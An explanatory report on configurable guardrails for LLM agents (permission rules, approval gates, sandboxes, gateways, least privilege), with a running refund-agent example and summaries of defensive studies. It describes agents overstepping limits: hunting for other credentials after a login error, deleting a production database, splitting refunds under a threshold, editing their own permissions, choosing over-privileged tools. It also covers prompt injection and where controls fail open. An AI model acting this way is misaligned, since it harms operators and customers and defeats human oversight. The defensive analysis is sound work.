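# Configurable guardrails and permission controls for LLM agents

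## Agents, tool calls and the rules around them

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which the model chooses actions by calling tools, the program carries them out, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Software engineers use agents to edit code and run tests, and companies use them to answer customers and search records. An agent can delete a file or pay out money as easily as it can write a paragraph, so the people who run agents usually add guardrails, which are checks outside the model's own judgement that can limit, block or flag what the agent does.

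Operators can configure many guardrails in a file or on an administration page, without changing the agent's code. The common ones are permission rules, approval gates, sandboxes and audit logs. Much of the thinking behind them dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and someone had to decide who could read or change what. Agents add a new difficulty because nobody can predict with confidence what access they will request next.

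### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with certain arguments.
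3. If the model has returned a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program queries the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's guide to its agent toolkit describes a short session in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass.

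The controls depend on steps 2 and 3 being separate. The model can only request an action, such as opening a file or moving money, and the surrounding program can refuse to carry it out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the controls between these steps and recommends treating the model as untrusted.

### The refund agent and its policy

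AWS illustrates the danger with an online retailer's customer-service agent. Without controls, the agent could pay refunds above the authorised limit, or look up one customer's data while handling another customer's session. The rest of this report uses a similar agent as its running example. It answers customers' messages and has four tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund, email a customer and query the retailer's database. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

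A permission rule is a configured statement that the agent program must allow, deny or ask about a certain kind of tool call. The full set of rules in force is the agent's policy. The refund agent starts with this one:

| Tool call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | allow |
| Issue a refund of up to $100 | allow |
| Issue a refund above $100 | ask |
| Issue a refund above $500 | deny |
| Email the customer who placed the order | allow |
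| Email any other address | deny |
| Run a database query | ask |
| Anything else | deny |

The program runs a call at once if the verdict is "allow", holds it until someone decides if the verdict is "ask", and refuses it if the verdict is "deny". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses these three words, while Codex calls the same verdicts "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden". OpenAI applies such rules to its own engineers' use of Codex. Everyday harmless commands run without approval, and rules can block specific dangerous ones or hold them until a person decides.

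A refund of $600 matches two rows of the table, one with "ask" and one with "deny". Under OpenAI's *Rules* documentation for Codex, the strictest matching verdict applies, so the program would refuse the refund. Claude Code gets the same result by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Anthropic explains that a narrow allow rule therefore cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

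The last row of the table is a default deny, so the program refuses anything that no rule allows. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with this idea in 1965. Their practical reason for it is that a mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things usually lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

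### One refund, four controls

Suppose a customer writes that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model first requests an order lookup, which the policy allows, and the result confirms the price and the delivery date. The model then requests the $180 refund.

Before running anything, the program compares this call with the permission rules. The call is to the refund tool and the amount is above $100, so the verdict is "ask". The program checks only the tool's name and arguments, not whether the coffee machine is really broken.

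An approval gate holds a tool call until a person approves or refuses it. For example, a supervisor might review an order, the amount and the customer's message before deciding. Some systems replace the person with a reviewing model, a second model that approves or blocks actions. Human approval takes time, and people who face too many requests stop reading them closely.

Once the supervisor approves, the refund tool runs inside a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. The retailer has set the sandbox so that the tool can contact only the payment service and the order database. If a fault or an intruder makes the tool try to send card details elsewhere, the connection fails. However, the sandbox does not check the amount, so it would allow a refund of $1,800 just as it would one of $180. Operators also need to know which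 tools a sandbox covers. In Codex, Bolin notes, it covers only the built-in tool that runs shell commands, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails.

The audit log records the call, its arguments, the rule that matched, the supervisor's name and the result. It records any change to the rules in a separate entry. The retailer needs the log to find out later why $180 left the account, although the log does not stop any calls.

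If the supervisor refuses, the loop continues. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. This is often what the retailer wants, since the agent may offer a replacement machine. But the agent may also try two $90 refunds, each below the threshold. A rule about single calls does not catch that, so the retailer also needs a rule on total refunds per order.

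### The same rule in three places

A retailer can put a business rule such as "refunds above $100 need a supervisor's approval" in its agent's prompt, in program code or in a settings file.

A rule in the prompt is written in plain English, so anyone with access to the prompt can change it quickly. The prompt can also hold guidance too vague for a formal rule, such as being generous to long-standing customers. But it is the least binding place for a rule. Anthropic states that instructions in the prompt shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits, and AWS warns that planted text or a model's own error can cause them to fail.

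A developer can write the rule into the refund tool's code, so that the tool stops if the amount exceeds $100 and no supervisor has approved the refund. A customer's message cannot override this check, however it is worded. But to raise the limit to $150, a developer has to edit the program, a colleague has to review the edit, and the retailer has to test and release a new version. AWS considers checks in code more robust than prompts, but hard to audit and manage when they are spread across many tools and services.

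In a settings file the rule might read:

`ask: issue_refund when amount > 100`

The agent program checks every refund call against this line, so the rule is as binding as a condition in the code, as long as every refund goes through that program. Changing the limit means editing one number. How soon the change takes effect depends on the product. Claude Code applies a rule added through its permissions dialog from the model's next tool call, even mid-task, while Codex has to be restarted before a new rules file takes effect. Teams can also keep the file under version control, which records who made each change and when.

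A settings file can express only the rules its format supports. In Claude Code's format, an ask or deny rule can compare an argument with a fixed value or a wildcard pattern, but it can't check whether one number is greater than another. To enforce the refund limit, a retailer using Claude Code would have to write a hook, a script that the agent program runs at a fixed point such as just before a tool call, and would again have code to maintain. Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, does have numerical comparisons, and one of AWS's sample policies permits refunds below $500.

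### Flexibility, maintainability and system integrity

Moving the $100 limit from code to a settings file makes it easier to change. Whether that is an improvement depends on three qualities that often conflict.

The international software-quality standard summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* defines flexibility as the degree to which a system can adapt to different or changing environments. For an agent's controls, flexibility is the range of policies the operator can apply without new code. The retailer may want a limit of $100 in one country and $200 in another, a higher limit after Christmas, and no refund rights for an agent still on trial.

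The same standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a system. Each of the retailer's exceptions is easy to add, but after forty of them, nobody can confidently predict what will happen to a $150 refund in January, and people are afraid to delete any. This flexibility makes the rules harder to maintain unless someone prunes them.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines *system integrity* as the quality a system has when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental. For guardrails, this means that the rules in force are the intended ones and that neither the agent nor a fault can alter or bypass them. Limits in a settings file are more at risk than limits built into a released program, because anyone who can write to the file can easily change them, which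 can include an agent with a file-editing tool. To guard against this, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a reviewing model replaces most approval prompts, by default treats an agent's changes to its own permission settings as something to block.

### Why a proposed action can be harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal incident log has several cases. One agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other credentials. Another tried to change the structure of a live production database. The refund agent would be overeager if it answered a complaint about a late parcel by refunding the whole order. Such actions are hard to spot because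 they look like sensible problem-solving.

An honest mistake is different in that the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it might think a shared resource is a test copy, or confuse one customer's order with another's.

In a prompt injection, the agent treats text planted in a page, file or tool result as an instruction. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, any of which could contain such text. Language models are inherently vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data in the same stream and do not reliably distinguish between them.

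The remaining possibility is that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. For example, a model that learned in training to seek high satisfaction scores might give out refunds to get them. When its Claude 4.6 models were in use, Anthropic reported that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

The defence in all four cases is to block the action, and a rule can do that without identifying the cause. A $500 limit blocks a $4,000 refund whether the agent is overeager, confused, following a planted instruction or pursuing a hidden goal. The cause matters more for actions the limits allow. A $60 refund on the wrong order breaks none of the rules in the table, and only a check that compares the order with the customer in the conversation would catch it.

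### Three older principles

Designers of agent controls rely heavily on ideas from the era of shared mainframes. The best known is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in a 1974 article on the Multics operating system: every program and every privileged user should work with the least privilege the job requires (quoted in Seamons, 2017). For the refund agent, this suggests a database account that can read orders but not change them.

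It is harder to say what an agent's job requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent chooses among several plans for the same goal, and that these plans need different permissions. To find out whether a parcel has arrived, the refund agent can look up one order or query the whole orders table. Either answers the question, but the second exposes every customer's purchases. The operator has to set the permissions before knowing which plan the model will pick.

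Separation of duties means that no party can complete a sensitive act alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and credit it to R. Needham in 1973. Their example is a bank safe-deposit box with two keys. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. At the retailer, the agent that proposes a refund cannot approve it, and the supervisor who approves refunds should not also be able to raise the limit.

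Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that the system check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. They were wary of saving time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. Zhou and Zhang add that one action by an agent can have effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, beyond the call that the program checked. The refund agent has a simpler gap if its database account can write as well as read, because a query could then mark an order as refunded and trigger the payment without going through the refund tool and its $500 limit.

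## Choosing where each rule is enforced

Whether a rule holds depends on where the operator enforces it. If only the refund tool enforces a $500 limit, a database query can still trigger a larger payment. The operator can enforce the rule "no refund above $500" at any of five points between the model and the payment.

| Place | What it can check | What it cannot check | Who usually maintains it | How a change takes effect |
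|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything in the conversation, including tone and intent | Whether the model complies | Anyone who can edit the prompt | With the next request that uses the new text |
| Agent code and hooks | The tool's name, its arguments and the agent's local files | What a command does once it has started | The agent's developers | With a new release, or when the edited script reaches each machine |
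| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, the caller's identity and, in some designs, the tool's response | Calls that take another route | A platform or security team | With one edit for every agent behind it |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | What an action means, such as the size of a refund | Whoever administers the machine | With an edit to the settings on each machine |
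| Target service's own access control | Every request that reaches the service, by any route | Which task the agent is working on | The service's owner | With a change to the service's rules or the agent's account |

The people who know what an agent should do often cannot write rules in the layers that enforce them most reliably. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classified 14 policy layers in production agent products and found that 5 of them depend on the model following its prompt. End users' rules mostly went into those 5 layers. Writing rules for the most reliable layers, such as operating-system controls, required a programmer's or administrator's rights.

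### The prompt

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls a rule in the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the operator can only ask the model to comply. In one of its examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. It is a mistake to rely on a soft control, such as a prompt, for a precise rule like this one, which ordinary access control could have enforced. A soft control is the best available option for vaguer rules, such as one against flattering the user, because nobody has a deterministic test for flattery.

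*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break a precise rule. It gave three models 200 tasks each, designed to tempt them to choose a forbidden tool, with 71 to 182 tools available. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Even with a prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest, Llama 3.1 8B chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. These are small models by current standards, and the test forced them to pick a tool every time, even if they would otherwise have declined. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, because they show that an operator who swaps one model for another cannot assume the same prompt will work as well.

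Many of the rules that teams keep in prompts could be enforced outside the model. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files of 64 popular software projects that use coding agents and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 83% concerned something that a program outside the model could observe, such as a command, a network connection or the contents of a file. The other 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style.

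### Agent code and hooks

A hook receives the proposed call as structured data just before the tool runs. In Claude Code, it can deny the call and return the reason to the model. Because the hook script runs on the same machine as the agent, it can also read local files, for example to find which command runs a project's tests.

A hook that checks tool calls can't see what a tool does after it starts. If an agent writes a script that commits code to a repository and runs it two steps later, the hook receives only the script's name when it runs. Zheng and colleagues tested this gap with 38 rules and 114 recorded violations. Checks at the level of tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, while the team's own engine, which monitors processes and files from inside the operating system's kernel, detected 77%. The team designed two-thirds of the violations to take an indirect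 route, so the figures measure how much tool-level checks miss when an agent goes around them, not how often agents do so.

Some hooks also fail open. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a Claude Code hook depends on a tool server that is not connected, the hook reports an error and execution continues. Anthropic also describes the filter that decides whether a hook runs on a given shell command as best-effort, and recommends permission rules for anything that must never happen. Hooks in a user's own settings file do not run in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which do not read that file.

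### The gateway

A gateway is a service between the agent and its tools that checks every call passing through it. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. AWS's gateway reads the caller's identity from a signed token that the model cannot alter, and checks the arguments, which the model writes, against the policy. It also removes from the agent's list any tool that the policy would always refuse. Uppala's proxy did the same, which by design reduced the rate of forbidden calls to zero.

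Some gateways check the service's response as well as the agent's request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that can narrow a query before it reaches the service, then remove records and fields from the response before the model reads them. The researchers tested it on mock versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, an IT help-desk system. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model or its answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. Agents given only written data-handling rules failed in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for agents that also had the proxy. With the proxy, the share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, although agents completed more work that was both useful and safe. The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the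 system.

Such a gateway needs a mapping that identifies which argument is the refund amount and which field holds a card number. It can't enforce a rule on a field that the mapping omits. Few tools provide this mapping. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared their output format. Someone has to write the missing mappings and revise them when a tool changes.

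### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox still restricts a command after it starts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, programs that the Codex agent launches inherit the same limits, so a script cannot escape them by calling another script. An operator sets the writable folders in a configuration file, separately from the policy on when the agent must ask for approval.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation says that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while permission rules control the built-in tools for reading and editing files. University of Vermont's staff guide, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, identifies the most common mistake as assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. By default, the network filter checks the name of the destination but not the contents of an encrypted connection. If the sandbox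 cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the operator has changed that setting. For fully unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient by itself and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

A sandbox also typically returns only "permission denied", so the agent has to guess which rule it broke. When Zheng and colleagues ran their kernel engine without explanations, it detected about as many violations as it did with them, but the agent went on to comply after only 31% of them. With an explanation, such as a note to run the tests first, the agent complied after 98%.

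### The target service

Every request to move money goes through the payment service, so a limit set there applies to the refund tool, a stray script and a direct query. In one test, the kernel engine failed to stop 28 of 106 unsafe tasks, partly because some of the damage happened inside services, where the engine could not observe it. For example, only a database's own controls could have blocked a change made inside that database.

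A service has no information about the job an agent has been assigned. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise issues from one engineering project, using a credential that can read issues from many. The service treats a request for another project's issues as valid, though the organisation never intended to allow it. The service's owner can issue a narrower credential, but someone then has to keep it in line with each assignment.

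### Measuring the layers separately

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured what several of these layers contribute on one system. In that system, a planner drafts each action, a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", an executor runs only the actions the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate and its accompanying components consist of 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules.

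The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks, which the system should allow
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attacks that disguise a dangerous command
- 31 attempts to alter or reuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, that should make the system stop

Jing fixed the cases before running any version and did not adjust them afterwards.

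Before testing the architecture, Jing tested instructions alone. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times, using the same prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised attacks. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, all five answers to a case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

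Jing's 78.1% figure counts "ask" as permission, on the assumption that nobody is there to answer or that the agent approves its own request. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous case by this count, yet it asked for approval in about a third of all its answers. At the retailer, those requests would have gone to a supervisor, who could have refused them. The 78.1% figure therefore describes an agent running unattended and probably overstates the danger of one with a working approval gate.

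Jing then compared eight variants of the system under the same counting rule. The table gives the five that show the main progression. The attack figures cover 117 disguised attacks and exclude five others that could not have run under any controls.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that applies rules to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
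| Full architecture, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a check that an approved file is unchanged | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Two of the other three variants were intermediate configurations. The third accepted only structured requests, with the operation and file paths in separate fields. It could process only 18 of the attacks, so its 22.2% attack success rate is not comparable with the other results.

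The first two steps in the table each change several things at once, so we cannot separate the effects of the individual mechanisms. The last two steps each add a single mechanism. The file check made no difference here because it targets approvals that someone alters afterwards. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. Many of those attacks used another spelling of a path, a link to a protected folder or a file operation written in Python. A rule that matches text has to cover each variation, whereas the operating system identifies the file the command would actually touch. Rules about files therefore belong in the sandbox, even if the gate repeats them.

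Jing's sandbox figures rest partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. To check the model, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The model had predicted a similar rate, 7.7%, but none of the five was among the cases it had predicted, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the model is accurate. One of the five attacks deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the agent's workspace. The paper's strongest evidence that the sandbox matters comes from a separate test that switched the real sandbox off and on. Among 88 attacks with valid results in both conditions, 45 ran only when the sandbox was off and none ran only when it was on.

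One researcher designed the system, the attacks and the scoring, and ran everything on a single Windows machine. The prompt-only models also judged a smaller sample than the architecture did, so the difference between 7.7% and 94.7% does not measure the architecture's benefit. Jing takes the comparison to show only the direction of the difference. The numbers will not transfer to a retailer's refund agent, which has no reason to run shell commands. The ordering of the layers is more likely to transfer to agents that run such commands.

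### One rule in two lists

The 11.1% of harmless tasks denied is 6 of 54. The modelled sandbox denied 11, but Jing reviewed each case and found that five only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed. The gate itself refused none of the 54.

Jing traces the remaining denials to a mismatch between two settings. The gate permitted writing to the workspace and the temporary folder, but the sandbox permitted writing only to the session's working directory. When a task tried to write a temporary file, the gate allowed it and the operating system then refused it, with each control applying its own list correctly.

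Jing advises aligning the lists, which the operator can do in two ways. Adding the temporary folder to the sandbox's list lets the task succeed but gives the agent slightly more access. If the operator instead removes the folder from the gate's list, the task still fails, but it fails at the gate, where the failure can be traced to a specific rule. Someone has to decide whether the agent should write temporary files, and a script can then generate both lists from that decision.

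Two hand-written lists need two edits for every change, often by different people on different schedules. The formats may also differ. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path, but in its file permission rules, a single leading slash means a path relative to the project, and an absolute path needs two. An administrator who copies a line from one list to the other changes its meaning without any error message. Claude Code reduces the duplication by merging the paths in file permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. When the sandbox is on, a permission rule that bans reading a folder therefore covers both the file-reading tool and shell commands. The same ban in the sandbox settings alone does not stop the file-reading tool from opening the folder.

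Jing's mismatch wasted work but let nothing dangerous through. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that separates the two kinds of mismatch:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

Controls stricter than the policy block some useful work, while looser controls fail to enforce it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service receives only the credential, so it correctly accepts a message to Bob. Each component follows its own rule, but the user's restriction is lost when the system converts the permission into a credential.

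Sharing one policy across several enforcement points reduces this risk but does not remove it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tested the same policy at points including a gateway and a hook. Some of them could not supply the facts a rule needed. For example, a hook's call does not record who delegated the task to whom, so a rule that depends on delegation cannot work there. The paper uses the same asymmetry as Zhou and Zhang, counting an extra refusal as a divergence if the system records it and an action that violates the policy as a bypass.

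Enforcing a limit in two places is worthwhile if the limit rarely changes and missing a violation would do serious harm. If someone adjusts the limit every month, the second copy will eventually be out of date.

### The case for a central gateway

An organisation with many agents can write its rules once, at a gateway, instead of repeating them in each agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documentation lists this as a main benefit, along with a central log of every decision. An auditor can read the policy without reading the agents' code, and the policy stays the same when the model is replaced. If the retailer has separate agents for refunds, deliveries and exchanges, it can raise the $100 threshold to $150 by editing the policy once instead of releasing a new version of all three agents.

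The alternative, generating a correct prompt for each agent and role, does not scale well. Uppala estimates that listing the permitted tools from a registry of 500 would take about 25,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) in every request. The proxy kept its rules in one file and added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per request, measured on a single machine without heavy traffic.

The main difficulty with a gateway is that it checks only what passes through it. Shell commands and built-in file tools usually bypass it, as does a tool server that an employee installs on a laptop. Agentic AI Foundation's *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (2026) reports a talk by Cecilia Liu of Docker about an engineer who found such a server through a web search and installed it without review. Liu recommended combining a gateway with sandboxed agents and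 the organisation's existing identity systems. A gateway may also approve the wrong tool. Uppala's proxy, for example, offers no defence if an attacker has tampered with the registry of tools. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which maps attacks on MCP systems, concludes that existing defences cover the systems' components unevenly.

An operator can block most calls that bypass the gateway by keeping the services' credentials inside it, because those calls then can't authenticate. But this makes the gateway a more attractive target. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account by the operators of a large company's gateway for model traffic, says that because the gateway holds credentials for every model provider, its security has to meet the standard of the most sensitive workload it serves. A gateway is also a shared point of failure. An outage stops every agent behind it if it fails closed,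 and a mistaken edit to its configuration affects all of them at once.

A central team also cannot write many rules without learning each project's details. Of the rules that Zheng and colleagues judged observable from outside the model, only 26% contained everything needed to apply them. Another 64% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite, and the rest depended on the current task. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent write its own detailed rules, under higher-level ones that it cannot weaken.

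This objection is serious for coding agents but much weaker for the retailer. A refund rule usually depends on an amount, an order and a customer, all of which can be included in the call. A gateway is therefore a good place to enforce most of the refund agent's policy, provided that something else prevents calls from bypassing it.

### Placing the refund agent's rules

| Rule | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
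| Be generous to long-standing customers | Prompt | Too vague for a formal check |
| Look up only the current customer's orders | Order service | It records who placed each order |
| Ask before a refund above $100 | Gateway | The threshold changes often and depends only on the amount |
| Refuse a refund above $500 | Gateway and payment service | A miss is expensive and the limit rarely changes |
| Cap total refunds per order | Payment service | It records refunds from every source |
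| Email only the customer who placed the order | Email tool's code | The tool can take an order number and find the address itself |
| Ask before a database query | Gateway | Every query goes through one tool |
| Never change data through a query | Database account | A read-only account holds by any route |
| Refuse anything else | Gateway for tools, sandbox for connections | Neither covers the other's ground |

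The payment service is a better place than the gateway to enforce the cap on total refunds, because it keeps a record of refunds from earlier sessions. AWS offers rules that keep a running total, but only within one session. A customer who receives $90 today and returns tomorrow starts a new session with a total of zero.

The sandbox around the agent program allows connections only to the model provider and the gateway. The refund tool runs in a separate sandbox behind the gateway. If planted text causes the agent to try to contact the payment service directly, the connection fails, and the agent also has no credential for that service.

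Only the $500 limit appears in two places. The retailer keeps the figure in one file, and a script uses it to set both the gateway's rule and the payment service's limit. If an update reaches only one of them, the lower figure applies until someone corrects the other.

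## Limiting what the agent can reach

A rule in the right place can still allow too much. If the refund agent's gateway holds an administrator's key to the payment service and no rule restricts its use, the agent can send payouts and change account details as well as issue refunds. Operators who apply least privilege often learn what the job requires by removing too much access and seeing which tasks fail.

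*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which least privilege applies: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which argument values the tool accepts, how much of the result returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives when the agent delegates part of a task. The agent also needs limits on files, network addresses, credentials, time and running totals.

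### Narrowing a broad grant

The operator lists the agent's tools and the tasks it must complete, then restricts one kind of access at a time and reruns the tasks after each change. Suppose the first trial version of the refund agent has every tool in the payment service's toolkit, a database account that can read and write, permission to email anyone and an unrestricted network connection. After this version completes every test task, the retailer starts restricting its access.

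| Kind of access | New limit | Task that breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email and database queries only | Cancelling a subscription | Staff do it |
| Argument values | Refunds up to $500, to the original card, on the current customer's order | Refunding a customer whose card has expired | Allow store credit as a second destination |
| Database | Read-only account | Correcting a misspelt address before dispatch | Add a tool that changes the address on one unshipped order |
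| Files | Read one folder of return labels, write nothing | Saving a customer's photo of the damage | Allow new files in one upload folder |
| Network | Payment service, order database and mail server only | Checking where the courier has taken a parcel | Add a tool that queries the courier's tracking service |
| Credentials | A token that covers one customer's orders | Tracing a gift for the person who received it | Staff do it |
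| Time | The token expires after 15 minutes | A refund that waits overnight for a supervisor | Issue a new token once the supervisor approves |
| Running totals | Refunds on an order cannot exceed its price, and the agent cannot refund more than $5,000 a day | A product recall | A manager raises the daily cap for the recall |

Most of these repairs add a narrow capability and leave the new limit in place. The misspelt address justifies adding a tool for correcting addresses, but not restoring write access to the whole database. If a task comes up only twice a month, leaving it to staff may be less work than maintaining another tool.

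The operator can also limit what a tool returns. For example, an order lookup tool can give the model only the last four digits of a card number, so a later mistake by the model cannot reveal the rest.

A limit on a running total can fail when calls are checked at the same time. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget, and note that its guarantee assumes it decides on calls one at a time. If two conversations each check a remaining budget of $300 before either refund is recorded, two $200 refunds both pass. The payment service therefore has to check the remaining budget and deduct the refund from it in a single operation.

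### Hidden tools, denied tools and limited arguments

An operator can hide a tool by leaving it off the list that the model receives. The model then seldom requests it, and each prompt is shorter. But Llama 3.1 8B still requested unlisted tools in 96 of 544 test scenarios, often after an error (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). The agent program must therefore also refuse any request for a hidden tool.

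A denied tool stays on the list, but the program refuses every call to it. The model receives the reason and can tell the customer that a person will deal with the request. The log records each attempt, which may be the first sign of a planted instruction. However, the agent wastes steps on calls that cannot succeed and may look for another way to get the same result.

The refund tool has to stay available, so the retailer can't hide it or deny all calls to it. A $60 refund to the customer's card and one to a stranger's card are both calls to that tool, and only a check on the argument values can distinguish them.

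### What three frameworks check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited specific versions of the public code for common agent software to see whether it makes this check. The audit covered LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. All three let developers choose which tools to expose, but by default none of them checks the argument values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail.

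LangChain finds the tool by the name the model supplied, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and runs it directly. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with restricted keys, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies. Checking an argument's form does not prevent a payment to a stranger, because a stranger's account number has the same form as the retailer's.

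Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by sending LangChain a fixed tool call that would replace a simulated merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default path executed the call. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because an outsider can trick it into using its authority.

These results apply to the default settings of particular versions. Developers can add their own checks or approval steps to LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the audit did not cover any checks inside Stripe's hosted service. But a retailer that has only chosen a tool list should assume that nothing checks the amounts.

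Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which shows what such a check can contain for payments:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Every restricted argument, such as the destination account, must have a value on the operator's list.
3. The amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that moves money must carry a unique reference where the policy requires one, so that a retry cannot pay twice.
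5. The gate refuses anything that fails a test or causes an error.

The wording of the third test matters because a rule that refuses only amounts above the ceiling would let through the special value "not a number", for which a comparison such as "greater than $500" is false. An early version of ScopeGate had this flaw. The refund agent's policy avoids it by denying requests by default.

ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test set and all 29 that an attacking model produced over 40 attempts. It also allowed all ten harmless calls, but ten is too few to measure false denials reliably. A gate that blocked one harmless call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the tests.

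Value checks matter most for the cheaper models that companies are likely to use for high-volume work. In a companion benchmark, planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the agent's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models.

### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Even with every argument limited, an agent may pick the most powerful of its permitted tools when a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three standard tools and three with higher privilege, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager and can either use the normal personnel system or overwrite the database directly.

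The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and a choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every standard one. Six of the eleven models made such choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

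Models chose over-privileged tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

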